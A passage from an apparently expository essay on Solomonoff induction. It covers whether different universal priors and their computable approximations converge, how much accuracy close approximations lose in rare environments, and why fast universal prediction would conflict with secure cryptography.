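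If the bit after the thousand 0s is another 0, V's special program is ruled out. From then on the two priors make identical predictions, because the extra bit on each of V's remaining programs halves all their weights and leaves the ratios unchanged. Defenders appeal to this convergence. But the number 1,000 was arbitrary, and a machine built with a billion instead would disagree with U about the billion-and-first bit, so there is no number of bits after which all universal priors agree.

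### In what sense the universal priors converge

In a computable environment μ, all universal priors are reliable, so with probability 1 their predictions converge to μ's and therefore to each other's. If μ is deterministic, only one sequence is possible, so the priors are certain to end up agreeing on it.

*On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences* (Hutter and Muchnik, 2006) bounds how often a universal prior's forecasts can be far off. The paper defines the gap between a forecast and the true probabilities as the sum of the squared differences between their square roots. Forecasting 0.6 when the true probability is 0.5 gives a gap of about 0.01. If a universal prior gives the true distribution μ a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the expected number of forecasts with a gap of at least 0.01 is at most about 6,900 over an infinite sequence. The chance that the number reaches 9,000 is less than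 one in 20,000. Two universal priors can disagree substantially only when at least one of them is far from the true probabilities, so the number of substantial disagreements is limited too.

Convergence with probability 1 still allows exceptions, and some of them look ordinary. A sequence is Martin-Löf random for a fair coin if it passes every test of randomness that a computer could carry out, such as having the right long-run frequency of 1s. Hutter and Muchnik prove that at least some universal priors fail to converge to 1/2 on some of these sequences.

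Hutter and Muchnik's proof starts with a universal prior M. They build a sequence by writing a 0 whenever this keeps M's probability for the n bits so far at or below 2⁻ⁿ, and a 1 otherwise. M's probability then never exceeds the fair coin's, which is enough to make the sequence random. Next they construct a leaky hypothesis q whose probability keeps switching between the fair coin's and half of it along the sequence. An equal mixture of M and q is also a universal prior, but M's predictions and the mixture's cannot both settle at 1/2. For example, if M's probability has settled at half the fair coin's, the mixture's probability for the next bit keeps returning to 1/3 and to 3/4. A second proof constructs a particular universal prior that fails. Hutter and Muchnik leave open whether any universal prior succeeds on every random sequence, though they find a narrower mixture that does.

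Sterkenburg reports more generally that for every pair of universal priors there are sequences on which their predictions never converge. In a computable environment, these sequences have a total probability of zero, so they can be ignored. Someone who prefers the optimality theorem because it assumes nothing about nature can't ignore them for that reason. Even so, the two priors dominate each other, so on every sequence their total log losses stay within a fixed number of bits of each other.

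### Neth's dilemma

Defenders of the ideal answer the charge of arbitrariness by appealing to convergence, and the charge of incomputability by appealing to approximation. Neth argues that they can't use both answers at once. The argument has four steps:

1. A predictor that someone can use must be computable. Its probabilities must also add up properly, since otherwise its user would accept a set of bets that together guarantee a loss.
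2. Every computable predictor of this kind gives probability zero to some computable infinite sequence. Putnam's sequence is one, since the predictor's loss on it grows without limit.
3. A second computable approximation may give that same sequence a positive probability.
4. If it does, the condition of the Blackwell–Dubins theorem fails, and nothing guarantees that the two predictors' forecasts will merge. By a 2018 theorem of Nielsen and Stewart, the second predictor must even give some positive probability to polarisation, in which the distance between their forecasts of the entire future rises to 1, the maximum.

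So the choice between approximations may matter however much data we see. To guarantee convergence, we would need priors that give every computable sequence a positive probability, and no computable prior does.

The third step is the easiest to dispute. Neth's example pairs a predictor that always assigns probability 1/2 to the next bit being 0 with one that always assigns it probability 1. A defender could say that neither is an approximation to the ideal. But two sensible approximations to the same universal prior can also disagree forever, which is more troubling.

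### Two forecasters with different limits

Suppose a machine has only three programs of interest. The first copies random bits to its output, like tossing a fair coin. The second prints a 1 at every prime-numbered position and a 0 elsewhere (0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...). It is short but slows down as the numbers grow. The third repeats the block 10011 forever without slowing down, but is longer because it has to store the block.

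Ann and Ben both approximate this machine's universal prior. Ann tightly limits program length but sets a loose limit on running time, so she keeps the coin and prime programs. Ben allows longer programs but excludes any that slow down, so he keeps the coin and block programs. For simplicity, each gives their two programs equal weight. Suppose the prime sequence arrives.

| Position | Bit observed | Ann's probability for it | Ben's probability for it |
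|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1 | 5/6 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1 | 9/10 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 0 | 17/18 | 1/2 |
| 11 | 1 | 2049/2050 | 1/2 |

The first bit refutes Ben's block program, so he is left with the coin and predicts 1/2 from then on. After a thousand bits he has lost 1,001 bits and Ann has lost less than one. If the repeating block arrives instead, their losses are reversed. If the bits come from a fair coin, both will almost certainly drop their patterns and agree on 1/2.

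Before any data arrives, Ann gives the prime sequence a probability of 1/2 and Ben gives it zero. So Ann thinks their forecasts have an even chance of polarising and an even chance of merging.

With looser limits, both forecasters would include all three programs and this disagreement would disappear, but others would remain. Given any computable predictor, we can construct the sequence that defeats it, then average the predictor equally with a program for that sequence. The new predictor is also computable and learns the sequence, while the original never does much better than guessing. An approximation with looser limits can include the same program, so every capped approximation disagrees forever, on some computable sequence, with a version of itself that has looser limits.

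If we can also choose the universal machine, every computable predictor is an approximation to some universal prior, so requiring a predictor to be an approximation rules out almost nothing. Sterkenburg observes that for any computable prediction method, we can define a universal machine and a set of caps so that the machine runs only that method within those caps.

In these examples, at least, one forecaster is right and the other has missed a pattern. But neither can find out in advance which of the other's patterns she should also include.

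### Can a defender keep both replies?

The easiest response, for those who can accept it, is to stop claiming objectivity. Subjective Bayesians hold that a prior expresses a person's own assumptions. Leonard Savage, a founder of this school, thought that some honest disagreements came from neither errors in reasoning nor poor communication. Neth says that the dilemma creates no new problem for subjectivists. But it does limit their frequent argument that the choice of prior matters little because different priors converge. If their priors are computable, they can guarantee convergence only by sharing assumptions stronger than computability. And a subjectivist who adopts a universal prior can no longer offer it as the answer to which prior to choose.

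Another response is to keep the exact ideal as the standard and treat approximations as calculating tools. On this view, Ann's real probabilities are those of the universal prior, and she uses her capped mixture only to estimate them. Neth grants that this would avoid the dilemma if anyone could adopt an incomputable prior. He doubts that a person or a machine can, since any physical agent seems able to represent and act on only computable probabilities. He seems right about action, at least, because Ann and Ben might claim the same ideal and still bet against each other forever. The universal prior includes both of their patterns and would settle their disagreement, but neither can compute it.

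A defender could argue that one machine is the natural choice, so different machines don't need to converge. V does look contrived, since it has a special instruction to print a thousand 0s followed by 1s. Hutter and Muchnik suggest looking for a class of natural machines with a variety of good mathematical properties, though they do not identify one. Sterkenburg replies that universal reliability can't justify choosing a particular machine, because every universal prior has it. He suspects that any argument for one machine would really be an argument for a particular inductive bias, the assumptions that let a method learn some patterns at the expense of others. Even if we found a natural machine, we would also need an argument for a natural way to approximate, because Ann and Ben use the same machine and still disagree due to their limits on length and time.

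The remaining option is to require less agreement. If two approximations are Bayesian mixtures that both include the true environment, both converge to the true probabilities with probability 1, and so to each other. Ann and Ben agree about the coin for this reason. Neth discusses a more ambitious version, which accepts only approximations that give probability zero to exactly the same events. These would all converge to each other, but they would rule out the same computable sequences from the start. This seems a serious drawback for a method whose appeal was that it could learn any computable pattern.

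The modest version still helps the defender, because for every computable environment there are limits beyond which the approximations agree. Any such environment has a program of some length and running time. Capped mixtures will agree in that environment, even if they use different machines, as long as their limits are loose enough to admit the program and leave room for an interpreter. Neth's argument shows that no single set of limits works for every computable environment.

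In his 2026 chapter on the dilemma, Sterkenburg agrees that two finite approximations need not converge even when a computable environment generates the data. He traces this to the loss of universal reliability, and recommends thinking hard about which assumptions a learning method should make instead of approximating a method that makes almost none. The modest version of convergence is compatible with that advice. It guarantees agreement only between forecasters who already share a true hypothesis, and this guarantee applies to any two such Bayesians, not just those who use Solomonoff induction.

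## How much accuracy does a close approximation lose?

Ann and Ben disagreed because each had left out a pattern. A better approximation might leave nothing out and only get its probabilities slightly wrong. Li and Teng, in a preprint from October 2026, prove that such a predictor loses very little on average but can do very badly in particular environments. They say they used AI tools to develop and draft all their proofs, which they then checked and revised. The main arguments are short enough to check by hand. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026), a preprint from the same month, also proves versions of the central bounds as special cases of more general ones.

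### What counts as close

Let ξ be a Bayesian mixture and ρ an approximation to it. Li and Teng measure closeness by the KL divergence over the whole sequence when ξ generates the data, and bound it by η bits. When a sequence comes from an environment drawn at random from the prior, ξ has the lowest possible expected total log loss, and ρ's is at most η bits higher.

This measure suits neural networks because they are usually trained to reduce log loss. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) argues that a network trained to predict the next symbol across many different tasks implicitly learns to do Bayesian inference about which task it faces. On that view, η measures how far the network falls short of the mixture.

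A small η is a demanding requirement because it applies to the whole run. A predictor whose expected loss exceeds the mixture's by 0.001 bits per symbol has a divergence of 1,000 bits after a million symbols. The divergence is infinite if ρ gives probability zero to any string to which ξ gives positive probability. A mixture of programs at most 20 bits long has this defect, because about two million programs cannot print all of the roughly one billion 30-bit strings. Adding a fair coin to the mixture with a small weight fixes this by giving every string positive probability.

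Looser standards of closeness permit much larger errors. *Prediction Under Imperfect Compression* (2026) concerns predictors that choose a single hypothesis. They add each hypothesis's complexity to the number of bits needed to encode the data with it, and look for the smallest total. Suppose the predictor may choose any hypothesis whose total is within 5% of the smallest. If the data are fair coin tosses, a coin that lands 1 with probability 0.6 encodes them with only about 3% more bits than necessary. The predictor could therefore use the biased coin forever, and its error would never shrink. The paper proves that for any such percentage, there is a permissible predictor that chooses a biased coin with probability at least 67/80 after any sufficiently large number of fair tosses.

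Li and Teng mainly measure accuracy by squared error. For each prediction, we square the difference between the predicted and true probabilities of a 0, do the same for a 1, and add the two. If the next bit is certain, giving it probability 0 scores 2, and giving it probability 1/2 scores 1/2. The totals below add these scores over the run and average over the sequences the environment might produce. They are twice what they would be if we counted only the probability of a 1.

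### The average loss

Suppose two environments are equally probable after some history. One gives a 1 probability 0.9 and the other gives it 0.5, so the mixture predicts 0.7. Counting only the probability of a 1, the mixture is off by 0.2 in either environment, for a squared error of 0.04. An approximation that predicts 0.8 has a squared error of 0.01 in the first environment and 0.09 in the second, which averages 0.05. The extra 0.01 equals the squared distance between 0.8 and 0.7.

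This always happens, because the mixture's prediction is the weighted average of the environments' predictions. The average squared distance from any point to a set of numbers equals the numbers' average squared distance from their mean, plus the squared distance between the point and that mean. Li and Teng sum this over the run and find that ρ's average error equals ξ's average error plus the total squared distance between ρ and ξ. That total is at most (ln 2)η. If η is 0.01 bits, the approximation adds less than 0.007 to the average error, however long the run.

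A similar result holds for log loss, where the average excess is exactly the KL divergence. But no such result holds for the square-root measure that Hutter and Muchnik used. Suppose the sequence is all 1s with probability 3/4 and all 0s with probability 1/4. The mixture gives an initial 1 probability 3/4, and its average error on this measure is about 0.45. A predictor that gives an initial 1 probability 9/10 has an average error of about 0.42. So the mixture doesn't have the lowest average error on this measure, and a slight move away from it in the wrong direction can increase that error by more than any fixed multiple of η.

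### The loss in a rare environment

Now consider a single deterministic environment that prints the sequence z and has a prior weight of 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. The exact mixture's total squared error in this environment is at most 20 ln 2, or about 14, even over an infinite run. Li and Teng construct an approximation that is close to the mixture but does far worse:

1. Find an opening stretch y of z that hardly any other environment would produce. The mixture's probability for y is then also about 2⁻²⁰.
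2. After y, replace the mixture's next N predictions along z with 1/2.
3. Copy the mixture everywhere else.

Replacing a prediction with 1/2 adds at most one bit of divergence at that point. But the KL divergence is an average over the sequences that the mixture would generate, and only about one in a million of them begins with y. Each spoiled prediction therefore adds about 2⁻²⁰ bits, so a limit of 0.01 bits allows 10,485 spoiled predictions. In the environment that prints z, y always occurs, so the predictor makes all of them. Each adds 1/2 to the squared error, for a total of about 5,240. The predictor's log loss also rises by 10,485 bits, whereas the exact mixture's log loss is at most 20 bits on the entire sequence.

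An added error of 5,240 in an environment with weight 2⁻²⁰ is consistent with the small average loss, because it adds only 0.005 to the average, which is within the limit of 0.007. A test of the predictor in 10,000 environments drawn from the prior would have less than a 1% chance of including this one.

The accuracy loss grows quickly as environments get rarer. The table assumes that η stays at 0.01 bits and that the mixture's probability for y equals the environment's weight.

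| Weight of the environment | Limit on the exact mixture's error | Predictions spoiled | Error added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁻¹⁰ | 7 | 10 | 5 |
| 2⁻²⁰ | 14 | 10,485 | 5,240 |
| 2⁻³⁰ | 21 | 10.7 million | 5.4 million |
| 2⁻⁴⁰ | 28 | 11 billion | 5.5 billion |

Each extra bit of complexity raises the limit on the exact mixture's error by about 0.7 and doubles the error that a close approximation can add. To keep the added error in the last row down to 10, η would have to be about 0.00000000002 bits.

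The total error can't be much larger than it is in this construction. Li and Teng prove that in an environment of weight w, the total error of an approximation within η is at most a constant times log(1/w) + η/w. With the best constants they give, the limit in the example with weight 2⁻²⁰ is about 7,920, and the construction's error is about two-thirds of this limit.

### Rare environments in the universal mixture

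The construction needs an environment whose opening stretch almost identifies it. Li and Teng show that Solomonoff's mixture contains infinitely many such environments, using a version without leaky hypotheses, rescaled so that the weights sum to 1. For each m, there are 2ᵐ strings made of m 1s, then a 0, then any m bits, such as 1110101 for m = 3. There are fewer than 2ᵐ programs shorter than m bits, so at least one of these strings has complexity m or more. The environment that prints this string followed by 0s forever is hardly more complex than the string itself.

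The run of 1s at the start shows where each string ends, so none of these strings is the beginning of another. The coding theorem therefore implies that the mixture's probability for each string is at most a constant times 2^(−K), where K is the string's complexity. The weight of the environment that prints the string is also about 2^(−K), so once the string has appeared, that environment has at least a fixed share of the mixture's weight. A close approximation can therefore add an error of order η·2^(K(μ)) in infinitely many environments μ.

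The spoiled predictor in this proof isn't computable, because it copies the universal mixture almost everywhere. Suwandi proves that computable predictors can have the same problem. A finite table can store the spoiled predictor's probabilities for a finite run, rounded accurately enough to preserve most of the loss in accuracy and stay within the same divergence. The table may be far too large to build. Suwandi leaves open whether limits on running time or size would reduce the worst-case loss.

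### How much weight should the worst case carry?

Some approximations with the same η have no such weakness. One example is a weighted average of the exact mixture, with weight 0.9931, and a fair coin, with weight 0.0069. By dominance, this average loses at most 0.01 bits relative to the exact mixture on any sequence, so its divergence is also at most 0.01 bits. We therefore can't tell from η whether an approximation's errors are spread thinly or concentrated in a few environments. Training to reduce average log loss doesn't ensure that they are spread thinly, because it gives little weight to errors in rare environments.

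The average result limits the prior weight of environments in which ρ's predictions differ greatly from the mixture's. With η at 0.01, the environments in which the total squared distance is 1 or more have a combined prior weight below 0.007. A subjective Bayesian whose prior expresses her real opinions might reasonably stop worrying, because she is more than 99% sure that she isn't in one of them.

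Someone who chose the universal prior to avoid making assumptions about the world can't use this answer. The ideal was attractive because its guarantee held in each computable environment separately, including those to which the prior gives very little weight. A forecaster faces only one world. If that world's shortest description is 1,000 bits long, its weight w is around 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and no achievable η makes η/w small.

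Li and Teng suggest that averaging explains why trained predictors can do well on benchmarks, which usually combine results over many tasks, yet fail on rare tasks. They compare this with knowledge distillation, in which a smaller network learns to imitate a larger one. Earlier studies of distillation found that average performance improved while performance for under-represented groups got worse. The comparison makes the explanation plausible, but the theorem concerns the worst predictor within a given divergence and doesn't establish that training produces such predictors.

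### Testing on a different mix of environments

Between the average over the prior and a single rare environment lies the case where the test environments come from a somewhat different distribution. Suppose that no environment is more than C times as probable in testing as under the original prior. Li and Teng compare the approximation with the mixture that uses the test distribution as its prior, which is the best possible predictor on average for those tests. The approximation's excess error is at most

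(ln 2)(√(log C) + √(Cη))²

where the logarithm is to base 2. With C = 1, this is the average result again. If we test on a single environment of weight w, then C = 1/w, and we get the limit of about 7,920 from the earlier example.

Suppose we care only about a family of environments that together hold 1% of the prior. Then C is 100, and if η is 0.01, the limit is about 8.9. As long as we average over the family, it doesn't matter how rare each environment in it is. About 4.6 of the 8.9 would remain even if η were zero, because the original mixture starts with the wrong prior for these tests.

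The theorem gives a reason to train more on important but rare tasks. If 10% of the training sequences came from the family, C would be 10 and the limit would fall to about 3.2. A similar calculation supports mixing in some old data when training continues on new tasks. If half the data comes from each source, C is 2 for both, and the limit is about 0.9 on either. These figures assume the network still gets within 0.01 bits of the new mixture, which may be harder.

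Changing the universal machine also changes the prior. If each environment's complexity differs by at most c between two machines, its weight can differ by a factor of up to 4^c. One factor of 2^c comes from the difference in complexity, and the other from rescaling the weights to sum to 1. For c = 10, 4^c is 2²⁰, so the limit with η = 0.01 is again about 7,920.

Li and Teng note that the guarantee keeps its form when the machine changes, though the constants may be large. Large constants weaken the guarantee much more for an approximation than for the exact ideal. If c is 100, a mixture that is exact for one machine has an excess error of at most about 140 when tested on the other machine's prior. For an approximation, the upper limit also includes η times 4¹⁰⁰, which is about 10⁶⁰. A particular approximation may do far better than this limit, but we can't assume that a predictor close to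 one universal prior is close to all of them.

### Learning from a finite amount of data

So far we have taken η as given, but a real predictor has to learn from a finite number of training sequences. Li and Teng divide its shortfall into three parts, which arise because the network may be unable to represent the mixture, training may not find the best fit to the data, and the data may be unrepresentative. They prove that the chance that the third part exceeds any fixed size falls exponentially with the number of training sequences.

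The expected divergence can still be infinite. Suppose the data are single tosses of a fair coin, and the learner must choose between two predictors. The first is certain of a 0, and the second gives 1 a probability of 1/4. If all m training tosses are 0, the learner chooses the first predictor. This happens with probability only 2⁻ᵐ, but the divergence is then infinite, so its average over possible training sets is infinite for every m.

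Squared error avoids this problem because it is never more than 2 for a single prediction. Li and Teng show that the expected excess, averaged over both training sets and environments, is at most the sum of the first two parts plus a term that shrinks exponentially as the amount of data grows.

The proof guarantees only a slow exponential rate, because the rate depends on the square of the probability of the least likely sequence. There are about a million sequences of 20 bits, so the least likely has a probability of at most 2⁻²⁰ under a universal mixture. At that probability, the bound on the chance of a large divergence stays above 1, and so excludes nothing, until there are more than eight trillion training sequences. A better proof might need far fewer. For a simplified transformer and a narrower family of learning tasks, *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) bounds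 the gap from the best Bayesian predictor by two terms. One reflects the limits of the network, and the other is roughly inversely proportional to the number of training prompts.

### Protecting the rare cases

A single limit on the overall divergence allows the errors to be concentrated in one place, so Li and Teng consider two training methods that would prevent this.

If the training tasks can be sorted into categories, training can aim to reduce the largest divergence in any category instead of the overall divergence. Suppose a category holds 1% of the prior and the network gets within 0.01 bits of that category's own mixture. Its average excess error there is then below 0.007, compared with the limit of 8.9 when only the overall divergence is 0.01. The network doesn't need the category labels after training. But the error can still be large in an individual environment that is rare within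 its category, or in kinds of environment that nobody thought to include.

The other approach needs no labels. Before averaging, we raise each sequence's total log loss to a power p of 2 or more. With p = 2, spoiling N predictions along one sequence counts as around N² instead of N, so a fixed limit on the average allows roughly the square root of the previous number of spoiled predictions. Li and Teng prove that the η/w in the worst-case bound becomes (η/w)^(1/p). In the earlier example, p = 2 would reduce this term from 10,486 to about 102.

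The comparison makes the new method look better than it is, because η now measures the excess in squared log loss. Total losses are often hundreds of bits, so a small error in the loss changes its square much more, and an η of 0.01 is harder to achieve. The best predictor under the new objective also differs from the mixture. Its log loss can exceed the mixture's by up to about log(2n) bits on a run of n bits, which is 21 bits for a run of a million. That increase seems modest given the extra protection, though the guarantee now depends on the run's length.

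### Why closeness cannot last forever

Li and Teng's upper bound implies that no computable predictor can stay within a finite divergence of the universal mixture forever. Suppose one did, with divergence at most η. Every computable environment has a positive weight w in the mixture, so the bound, log(1/w) + η/w, would be finite, and so would the predictor's total squared error in that environment. But Putnam's argument constructs a computable sequence on which the predictor's squared error is at least 0.48 for every bit, so its total is infinite.

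Suwandi proves this directly and shows how fast the divergence must grow. On his version of Putnam's sequence, the predictor never gives the next bit a probability above 5/8. If the mixture gives that sequence weight w, the divergence after H predictions is at least 0.678wH − 1 bits.

This growth can take a very long time to matter. If the program that generates the sequence is about 1,000 bits long, w is around 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and the lower bound stays below zero until H reaches about 10³⁰¹. So the result doesn't rule out a computable predictor that stays very close to the universal mixture over any run that a person or machine could complete.

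Li and Teng's guarantees for computable predictors therefore cover either finite runs or mixtures over smaller classes of hypotheses. A mixture of finitely many programs that always finish is itself computable, so a computable predictor can have zero divergence from it over an unlimited run. However, the guarantees then cover only the environments in the mixture's class.

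## Can a good approximation be computed fast enough to use?

A computable mixture may still take far too long to calculate. If it covers every program of up to 100 bits, there are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ strings to try. At a billion strings per second, one prediction would take about 80 trillion years.

Computer scientists usually call an algorithm fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. A running time of 2ⁿ soon becomes impractical as n grows. A computable approximation is useful only if it is also fast, or if the inputs stay very small.

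### What it costs to search for a program

Instead of averaging over all programs, we could look for a single short one that prints the sequence so far and use its further output as our forecast. Levin published a search method for this in 1973. In round k, it runs every program of L bits for 2^(k−L) steps, so each extra bit halves the time a program gets. A program of L bits that needs t steps succeeds in round L + log t, and by then the search has taken about 2ᴸ × t steps. *The program is still there* (Silva, 2026) gives the same running time in terms of Levin's complexity measure Kt, the smallest value of L + log t among the programs that print the sequence. The search takes at most a constant times 2^Kt steps.

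| Length of the program | Steps it needs | Steps for the search | Time at a billion steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1,000 | 10⁹ | 1 second |
| 50 bits | 1,000 | 10¹⁸ | 36 years |
| 100 bits | 1,000 | 10³³ | 40 quadrillion years |

Knowing something about the program in advance can shorten the search. Silva built a system that looks for programs behind integer sequences and cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to a simple rule. It accepts a program only if it is shorter than the data and correctly predicts unseen terms. The system found programs for 2,383 of 3,914 candidates, but many candidates were duplicates, and it solved only 606 of the 2,095 distinct ones. One success was the chaotic automaton Rule 30, for which a 74.5-bit program prints the first 500 terms of the central column. Trying all programs of that length at a billion per second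 would take about 850,000 years.

Part of Silva's system works out a program's structure from the data instead of guessing and checking. In one of his examples, the program contains a hidden k-bit number, and a guess scores zero unless every bit is right. A search guided only by scores needs about 2ᵏ⁻¹ guesses on average, whereas a few arithmetic operations per bit recover the number from the first term of the output. But this method works only for programs with the expected structure. Silva proves, under fairly strict conditions, that each bit of structural knowledge built into a score-based search can at most halve the number of guesses remaining.

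### Making slow programs count for less

A mixture can avoid depending on slow programs by giving them less weight. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such a prior, the speed prior, in 2002. A simple version divides each program's usual weight by t, the number of steps the program has taken to print the sequence so far. By dominance, the mixture's total log loss on the output of an L-bit program is at most L + log t bits.

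If the program prints n bits in n² steps, the extra loss is 2 log n, or about 40 bits after a million symbols. If it takes 2ⁿ steps, the extra loss is n bits, and the guarantee is no better than what guessing would achieve. The speed prior can therefore be computable without contradicting Putnam's argument. It still fails to predict some computable sequence, but every program for that sequence is extremely slow.

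The speed prior is itself slow to compute, because penalising slow programs still leaves all the fast ones to consider. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Leike and Hutter, 2016) analyses a version like this one. It gives an algorithm that computes the prior in doubly exponential time, which grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, and proves that no algorithm computes it in polynomial time.

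Another option is to fix a time limit t and ignore any program that exceeds it. The time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity Kᵗ(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. We can calculate it by trying every program up to about the length of x, which takes around 2ⁿ × t steps if x is n bits long. We can quickly check whether a given short program prints x in time, but nobody knows a fast way to find one in general.

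The same time limit gives a time-bounded universal distribution. To sample from it, we feed random bits to a universal machine and take whatever it has printed after t steps. Each sample takes only t steps, but to predict we need samples that begin with the observed history. If the history is 1,000 bits long and has no simple pattern, the chance that a sample begins with it may be about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so we can't keep sampling until one does. Most of the difficulty in fast prediction comes from conditioning on a history.

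### A sequence that is easy to generate and hard to predict

A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that expands a short random seed into a longer string. It is secure if no fast test can distinguish its output from truly random bits with more than a negligible advantage. Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that a generator is secure exactly when no fast predictor can guess the next bit of its output correctly noticeably more than half the time (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, 2026).

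Suppose a secure generator expands a random 128-bit seed into a million bits. Its code and the seed make a program for the whole sequence, so the ideal's total log loss is at most about 128 bits plus a constant that covers the code. If we knew the code, we could use a Bayesian mixture with one hypothesis for each seed instead of the ideal, and its total loss would be at most 128 bits. After about 140 bits, the true seed would almost certainly be the only one that still fit. This mixture is computable, but it has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ hypotheses. A machine that tested 10¹⁸ of them per second would need about 11 trillion years to test them all.

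A fast predictor loses about a million bits on the same sequence. To see why, we can turn the predictor into a test of randomness. A string passes if the predictor's total loss on it is below 999,960 bits, which means the predictor gave it a probability above 2^(−999,960). The probabilities of all million-bit strings add up to 1, so fewer than 2^(999,960) strings can pass. A truly random string therefore passes with probability below 2⁻⁴⁰, which is less than one in a trillion. Because the test is fast, the output of a secure generator can pass only slightly more often than a truly random string. So if the generator is secure, the predictor loses at least 999,960 bits for almost every seed, at most 40 fewer than it would lose by always answering 1/2.

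This is worse than Putnam's result in one respect, because the rivals can be faster than the predictor. The program that produces Putnam's sequence has to simulate the predictor, so it is slower, and his result leaves open whether a predictor with enough time could match every rival that is somewhat faster than itself. Here, a rival with the right seed built in runs as fast as the generator and predicts the sequence perfectly, and no fast predictor can match all 2¹²⁸ such rivals. Capping program length and running time doesn't help either. If the caps are loose enough to admit the generator and its seed, the capped mixture would predict the sequence well, but nobody could calculate its predictions in time.

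The formal definition of security concerns seeds of increasing length, and nobody has proved that a secure generator exists. For a particular generator with a 128-bit seed, cryptographers claim that no attack is much faster than trying the seeds one by one. They trust such claims because many people have looked for a faster attack and failed.

### Why fast universal prediction would break cryptography

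Secure generators exist if and only if one-way functions do. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate one-way function because it is quick, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. A large quantum computer could recover them quickly, though other candidates have no known quantum attack. In *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, Liu and Pass (2020) call the existence of one-way functions the most important open problem in cryptography.

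If one-way functions exist, the generator argument shows that no fast predictor can match the ideal even in environments that are themselves fast. Russell Impagliazzo and Levin proved in 1990 that the link also runs the other way. Chakraborty, Hulett and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions*, state their result as an equivalence: universal extrapolation is possible if and only if one-way functions do not exist. Universal extrapolation means working backwards from the output of any fast random process to a typical set of coin flips that could have produced it. It yields predictions as follows:

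1. Treat the environment as a fast program that turns random coin flips into a sequence. The function from coin flips to the first n bits of the sequence is then easy to compute.
2. Given the observed history, invert this function to find coin flips that would have produced it. If there are many possibilities, choose among them at random.
3. Run the program on those coin flips past the end of the history, and read off the next bit. Its probability of being 1 is close to the true one.

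If we don't know the environment's program, we can use a universal machine with a time limit instead. The inversion in step 2 may then fail on histories that the universal machine rarely produces, and these may include every history of a complex environment. This average guarantee has the same weakness as the one for Li and Teng's close approximations.

Liu and Pass connect cryptography to compression by proving that one-way functions exist if and only if Kᵗ is mildly hard to compute on average, for any polynomial time limit t somewhat larger than n. "Mildly hard" means that every fast algorithm gets Kᵗ wrong for at least a fraction 1/p(n) of n-bit strings, where p is some fixed polynomial. This is a weak requirement because nearly all strings are almost incompressible. An algorithm that always answers 1,000 for a 1,000-bit string is within about 20 bits of the truth for all but roughly one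 string in a million. By their theorem, a fast algorithm that did slightly better than such a guess would break every one-way function.

One half of the proof shows that Kᵗ is easy to compute for most strings if a certain function is easy to invert. The function takes a number L and a string of bits, runs the first L bits as a program for t steps, then outputs L and whatever the program printed. To compute Kᵗ(z), we try to invert this function on (1, z), then (2, z), and so on. The first success gives the length of the shortest program that prints z within t steps. Inversion may occasionally fail, but Liu and Pass use a counting argument to show that these failures affect only a small fraction of strings.

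Even a very weak learner would break secure cryptography if it were fast and general enough. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* considers a learner that sees labelled examples of a function chosen at random by some fast process. The learner only has to predict the labels of new examples slightly better than chance, on average over both functions and examples. If a fast learner could do this for every such process, one-way functions could not exist, because the function could be a cipher with a random key, and the learner would then predict the cipher's output better than chance.

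### What fast prediction would require

The survey also presents a positive theorem about time-bounded Solomonoff induction. The environment is a randomised program of at most s bits that produces m blocks of n bits each within t steps. After seeing some of the blocks, the predictor must generate a possible next block, with probabilities within ε of the true ones except in a fraction δ of cases. According to the theorem, a randomised algorithm can do this in time polynomial in n, m, s, t, 1/ε and 1/δ, as long as m is at least about n²s/(ε⁶δ⁵).

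The theorem's one assumption is that a fast randomised algorithm can estimate how compressible any string is. Given a string x and a time limit t, the algorithm must usually return a number that is at least K(x) and at most Kᵗ(x) plus a multiple of the logarithm of x's length. It doesn't have to compute K(x) exactly, which would be impossible.

The fast predictor in the theorem needs far more data than the ideal, which needs at most about s/(ε²δ) blocks. For a 1,000-bit program and one-bit blocks, with ε and δ both 0.1, the ideal needs around a million bits and the fast predictor around 10¹⁴, ignoring constants and logarithms. The survey lists closing this gap as an open problem.

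The proof must handle histories that are slow to condition on. Impagliazzo and Levin, and later Hirahara and Nanashima (2023), developed a procedure for sampling the continuation of a history, but its running time is exponential in the history's computational depth. This depth is roughly the number of bits we could save in describing the history by dropping the time limit, and for an s-bit environment it can be about s. The proof therefore cuts the history into stretches, gives the earlier ones to the universal machine as extra input, and conditions only on the current stretch. The depths of the stretches add up to about s, plus a logarithmic amount for each, so with enough stretches, most are shallow enough for fast sampling.

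The assumption is false if cryptography is secure. The estimator would have to give a low value for the output of our generator, which has a Kᵗ of only 128 bits plus the length of the code, and a high value for a truly random string of a million bits, which almost always has a K of about a million. It would then distinguish the two and break the generator. The theorem shows that estimating compressibility quickly would be enough for fast universal prediction, but doing so is probably impossible.

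### Conditioning is hard in ordinary Bayesian models too

Some priors other than universal ones are also slow to update. A Bayesian network describes how a set of variables, such as diseases and symptoms, depend on one another. Each variable has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of a few other variables. The usual task is to find one variable's probabilities after observing some of the others.

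Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for it would give a fast way to solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check. The proof builds a logic puzzle into a network. For example, the puzzle might be to arrange 100 coins so that they meet a list of conditions such as "coin 1 is heads or coin 7 is tails or coin 30 is heads". The network treats the coins as fair flips and includes a variable Y that equals 1 if they meet every condition. The probability that Y is 1 is the number of solutions divided by 2¹⁰⁰, so calculating it exactly would show whether the puzzle has a solution.

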